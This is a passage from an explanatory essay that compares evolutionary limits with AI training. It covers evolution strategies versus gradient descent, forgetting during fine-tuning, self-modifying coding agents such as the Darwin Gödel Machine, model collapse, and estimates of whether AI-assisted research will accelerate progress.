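It is unclear how large the population needs to be. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with a population of only two after changing how they processed the scores, so the need for 30 may partly reflect a detail of the method. But *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable in models of this size unless researchers first restrict the search to a few useful directions, because random changes are almost at right angles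 to the best direction. They are, but this prevents progress only if the sideways movement does harm.

The low effective dimension also seems to come from pretraining, which uses gradients. MeZO worked only when Malladi and colleagues phrased each task as a prompt resembling the model's pretraining text. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, reported that random parameter changes that improve performance on a task are common around large pretrained models but extremely rare around small ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar test on 18 models and found changes that improved grade-school mathematics in 12 of them. But some of these gains may have a simpler cause. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, matched or exceeded them on most reasoning tasks without changing any parameters. They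 added random biases to the model's outputs, selected the best versions and let those vote.

### Are there bad local optima?

A gradient shows only the local slope, so gradient descent could still stop at a poor local optimum. In 2015 Choromanska and colleagues argued in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that this is unlikely in large networks (summarised in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, 2016). Like Kauffman, they used a model borrowed from the physics of spin glasses, but they reached the opposite conclusion.

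On Kauffman's fully random landscape, a mediocre genotype is a peak if its *n* neighbours are all worse. The landscape in Choromanska's model is smooth, and a point where the slope is zero is a minimum only if the surface curves upwards in every direction. At high loss, the surface around such a point almost always curves downwards in some directions, so the search can continue. It curves upwards in every direction only close to the lowest possible loss. In a standard spin-glass model where parameters interact in threes, nearly all local minima lie at least 98 percent of the way from the average value to the best. Walks on Kauffman's landscapes with 96 genes and every possible interaction got only about a quarter of the way from average to best.

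The contrast comes partly from different assumptions. In the spin-glass model, the number of parameters that interact in each term stays fixed as the model grows. If the number of interactions per gene also stays fixed in the NK model, its peaks don't get lower as genes are added.

The spin-glass model also simplifies real networks drastically. For example, it assumes that the input does not affect which paths through the network are active. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, call the model's assumptions very strong. They extended the calculation to other kinds of artificial neuron and found both strengths and weaknesses in the approach. The model shows that many dimensions can remove traps, but it is weak evidence about any particular network.

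Hoy and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though only for fine-tuning. They blended the parameters of two models, one trained by evolution strategies and the other by GRPO, in several proportions. Training had moved the two models' parameters in almost unrelated directions, but none of the blends performed much worse than the original two, so the two solutions were not separate peaks with a valley between them.

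### Interference and forgetting

Calculating the slope for one task does not protect the others. If *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients for two skills, a small step of size *η* that improves skill A changes the loss on skill B by about

−*η* (*g*_A · *g*_B)

The product in brackets is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, so both skills improve. When they point in opposing directions, training on A makes B worse, much as a pleiotropic mutation can improve one trait and harm another.

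Hoy and colleagues measured this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. They also gave it tests of general knowledge and of following instructions, which were not part of the training. A smaller model from another family went through the same four tasks once:

| | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved by the parameters | 173 | 1.84 |
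| General knowledge, before and after | 77.5% → 73.8% | 77.5% → 78.3% |
| Following instructions, before and after | 79.7% → 81.9% | 79.7% → 78.4% |
| Countdown, after its own training and after all four tasks | 74.5% → 64.9% | 69.2% → 70.5% |
| The same in the smaller model | 37.4% → 20.3% | 37.8% → 40.3% |

Evolution strategies caused more forgetting on most of these measures, though the results varied widely between runs. Training on one task could also improve performance on another. With evolution strategies, for example, the larger model's chemistry score rose from about 63 to 69 percent before it had any chemistry training.

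Abdi and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on an earlier skill, choosing sensible endings for short passages. That score fell by about 10 percent from its best value under evolution strategies but stayed stable under GRPO. Under evolution strategies, it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. They tested forgetting in only one model and on one earlier skill.

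The random drift is a likely cause. Directions that are flat for the new task may not be flat for older skills, and even slight curvature does harm if the parameters move far enough. Drift can also undo progress on the task itself. Liang and colleagues found that scores often rose, peaked and then declined under fixed training settings, with both GRPO and evolution strategies. Their explanation is that the model improves quickly in the few steep directions, while random errors build up slowly in the many shallow ones. In their model, larger populations reduce the decline because they average out more of the noise. The decline resembles Kauffman and Levin's second limit, in which recurring mutations pull a population off its peak.

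Gradient methods avoid much of this drift but can still cause forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counted the individual questions that models answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses because newly correct answers offset them. Further pretraining on a specialised subject caused moderate forgetting. Training the original pretrained models on instructions or by reinforcement learning caused low to moderate forgetting and moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic. Merging the parameters of different models did not reliably reduce forgetting.

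Training on one skill also interferes with others more than the number of dimensions would suggest. Two random directions among a billion parameters are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.00003. If gradients for unrelated skills were like random directions, training on one would hardly affect the other. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives this prediction for safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and reports that real fine-tuning systematically violates it. Skills evidently share some of the few directions that matter, so a low effective dimension may make a model easy to adjust but also make it easy to disturb the model's older skills.

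New skills can be fragile too. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* reports that training on a narrow set of examples often produces changes that further training easily reverses. Its experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. Engineers can reduce the problem by mixing some pretraining data into the new examples, so that the gradient reflects old skills as well as new ones.

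## Do these limits apply to AI systems that improve AI systems?

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters, but someone still has to write the code, choose the training data and design the network's architecture. AI systems now do part of this work. If each improvement makes the next one harder, progress could slow even as these systems get better at the work. Writers on AI have used biology to argue both for and against such a slowdown.

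### The complexity brake and the human brain

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045, arguing that a "complexity brake" would slow progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the human brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought human-level AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch.

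This evidence is about how hard a brain is to understand, which may have little to do with how hard it is to improve. Developers have since built capable language models without understanding the brain in detail, so slowing progress in neuroscience has delayed AI less than Allen and Greaves expected.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the complexity brake to AI development. He expects AI systems to become central to that work, but progress to look more linear than exponential. One of his reasons resembles pleiotropy. He estimates from experience, not measurement, that in the training after pretraining, over 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without harming the model on other tasks.

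In 2013 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence against the idea that improvement slows as complexity grows. Brain volume in our lineage roughly tripled in three million years, and he saw no sign that each improvement took natural selection longer than the last. He took the growth as evidence that extra brain tissue had become more valuable, presumably because evolution had improved the wiring.

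Fossil skulls show brain volume, but not how much each increase added to intelligence or fitness. We also study the human lineage because it produced us, and its fossils would look the same even if complexity had stopped most other ape lineages from improving. And humans have about as many genes as other apes, so a theory in which adding genes causes the slowdown predicts none here. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence on either side, and it's more useful to ask which of the biological mechanisms have a counterpart in AI.

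### Language models as a source of mutations

Friedberg's attempt to evolve programs in 1959 failed because random changes scrambled the code. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which has a language model propose the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. A user supplies an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions. The language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs found so far, and the evaluator scores the results. Because the model has learned from a great deal of human code, its changes are much more likely to make sense than random ones.

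AlphaEvolve also avoids relying on a single best program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system's database can divide programs into separate "islands" or use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. So a program that leads to no further improvement need not take over the whole population.

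AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Its developers also reported that it recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. It sped up one part of the training code for Gemini, the language model it runs on, by 23 percent, but this shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent. That implies that part had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

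People still had to define what counted as an improvement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The method has spread quickly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the same idea to the system doing the searching. It starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run tests. The agent rewrites its own code, and the new version joins an archive if it still works. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next one. The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. Agents improved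 less in experiments without the archive or without self-modification.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can return to an older agent in its archive and branch off again. Natural selection lacks this option. In Woods and colleagues' experiment, the *E. coli* that took an early lead could not undo the mutation that later held them back.

It did not change its underlying language model or its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Suppose agent A scores 40 percent and its descendants average 42, while agent B scores 35 percent and its descendants average 48. Selection on present scores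 would favour A, but this method favours B. It selects for evolvability directly, which natural selection can do only under special conditions.

Some limits remain even when proposals improve. If a model has a 1 percent chance of proposing a particular improvement, 300 independent attempts will find it about 95 percent of the time, but more attempts don't help if the chance is zero. Lambert expects large teams of AI agents to have this problem because similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

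Chance also affects which changes survive. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an agent that answers half correctly has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so a developer could easily discard a change that improves the agent by half a point or keep one that makes it slightly worse. This resembles random drift, but developers can reduce it by running more tests, whereas a species can't easily enlarge its population.

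### Replacing the foundations

Engineers can also replace a part that everything else depends on. Before 2017, most language-processing networks read text one word at a time. Researchers at Google then introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage in parallel, and within a few years developers across the field had adopted it. Developers can keep the old system running until the new one works, but an animal lineage cannot replace such a part as freely, because every intermediate embryo has to survive.

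A design becomes harder to replace as other things come to depend on it. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery": a research idea may win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Suppose a new architecture needs 20 percent fewer calculations than the transformer. If years of tuning let the transformer use 50 percent of a chip's capacity, and the untuned architecture uses only 25 percent, the new one takes 1.6 times as long to train, although it would take only 0.8 times as long with equal tuning.

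The new design therefore starts in a fitness valley. Unlike natural selection, a company can anticipate the later gain and pay for the work needed to cross the valley. AI systems that tune code, such as AlphaEvolve, could also make that work cheaper.

Current methods may also depend on growing computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that advances in training methods have helped large models more than small ones. It suggests that researchers may have found methods that favor large models because they expected to have more computing power each year. If so, progress could slow when that growth stops, until researchers find methods that suit a fixed amount of computing power.

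### Copies and successors

Computers can copy a model's parameters exactly and detect the rare errors, so copying errors don't limit a model's size the way Eigen calculated they limit a genome's. But developers usually train a successor rather than just copy the old model, and some of the training data may come from earlier models.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it write the training text for the next version, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, a decline they called "model collapse". Given a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation continued it with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

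When each AI model learns only from documents written by the previous one, rare patterns disappear first. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000 on average, and the next model trains on 10,000 documents, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the fact, and then later models can't learn it. The closest biological parallel is the loss of rare variants through random drift.

However, Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping 10 percent of the original data greatly reduced the damage. In the same year Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that developers would normally add generated data to the old data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, if the first round of training leaves an error of *c*, the error after *n* rounds is approximately

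with replacement: *c* × *n*

with accumulation: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

When the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its random errors shift the model only 1/*n* as much. The formula measures squared error, so its terms shrink as 1/*n*². After 100 rounds, the error is 100*c* with replacement but about 1.6*c* with accumulation, where it never exceeds 1.65*c*.

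Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied with a different model, in which larger training sets can stop improving performance even if only 1 percent of the data is generated. Their result assumes that the generated data are worse than the real data and that nobody removes the bad examples, though developers often can. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists STaR among the training loops that use a model's own output. STaR keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and discards most of the rest. If 30 percent of a model's answers are wrong and a checker catches 90 percent of those, about 4 percent of the remaining answers are wrong.

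This kind of selection can make each generation better than the last, but it needs a reliable checker, which mathematics and programming often have. Errors in a historical essay or a long-term research plan are harder to detect and more likely to pass to the next model.

### The measured pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year. In another analysis, Epoch AI split the record at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

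Within the recent period the pace has been strikingly steady:

| Period | Change in best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 (o1-mini to GPT-5) | 136.6 → 150.0 | 15 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 (GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5) | 150.0 → 162.5 | 15 |

The 90 percent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the second rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 19. These figures therefore don't rule out a moderate slowdown or acceleration.

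AI developers report that their systems already help with research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's count that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet in its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its research staff and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI.

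More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

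Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's help with research would make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

"Efficiency" here means how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and one unit is a 2.7-fold improvement. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so they set the return to research at 1. A unit of efficiency is worth about 6.5 index points, so the condition holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than about 15 percent.

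One estimate of the actual figure uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a gain of one point would eventually produce a further 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, so the feedback speeds up progress but shrinks with each round.

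Cunningham and colleagues call this calibration very rough, and its conclusion could change. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9. But they think the fourfold speedup is probably exaggerated. A twofold speedup, the top of the range in another survey, would lower their estimate to about 4 percent per point. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the economists write that they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least sure how strongly gains in model capability speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

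### What a steady pace can hide

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year only because research inputs also triple, AI is getting harder to improve in one sense. With a return of 1, the same research effort would produce only a third of the percentage gain it did before efficiency tripled. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have also needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

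Growing complexity could be why progress slows. Each change to a larger system might interfere with more existing parts, so engineers would need more time and tests. But researchers may also have used the easiest ideas first. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria adapted more and more slowly without becoming notably more complex. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip. Shortages of data, computing power or human reviewers would slow progress too.

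A steady pace is equally poor evidence that complexity does no harm. If AI tools doubled what each researcher could do in a day while growing complexity doubled the work each improvement takes, the index would rise at the same rate as if neither had happened. Inputs are also changing too quickly for researchers to separate these effects. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite.

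The choice of scale causes another problem, as it did with fitness in the NK model. On the Epoch index, progress since 2024 has been linear. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which turns the same data into exponential growth. Neither scale measures how much harder the latest improvement was to find than earlier ones.

To separate the effect of complexity from the other causes, researchers could give similar teams, or copies of the same AI agent, equal time and computing power to improve a simple system and a complex one, with both systems starting equally far below the best known performance. Cunningham and colleagues propose a related experiment, in which AI companies would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. That would measure how much each input matters, but the teams would also need to work on systems of different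 complexity to test whether complexity slows improvement.
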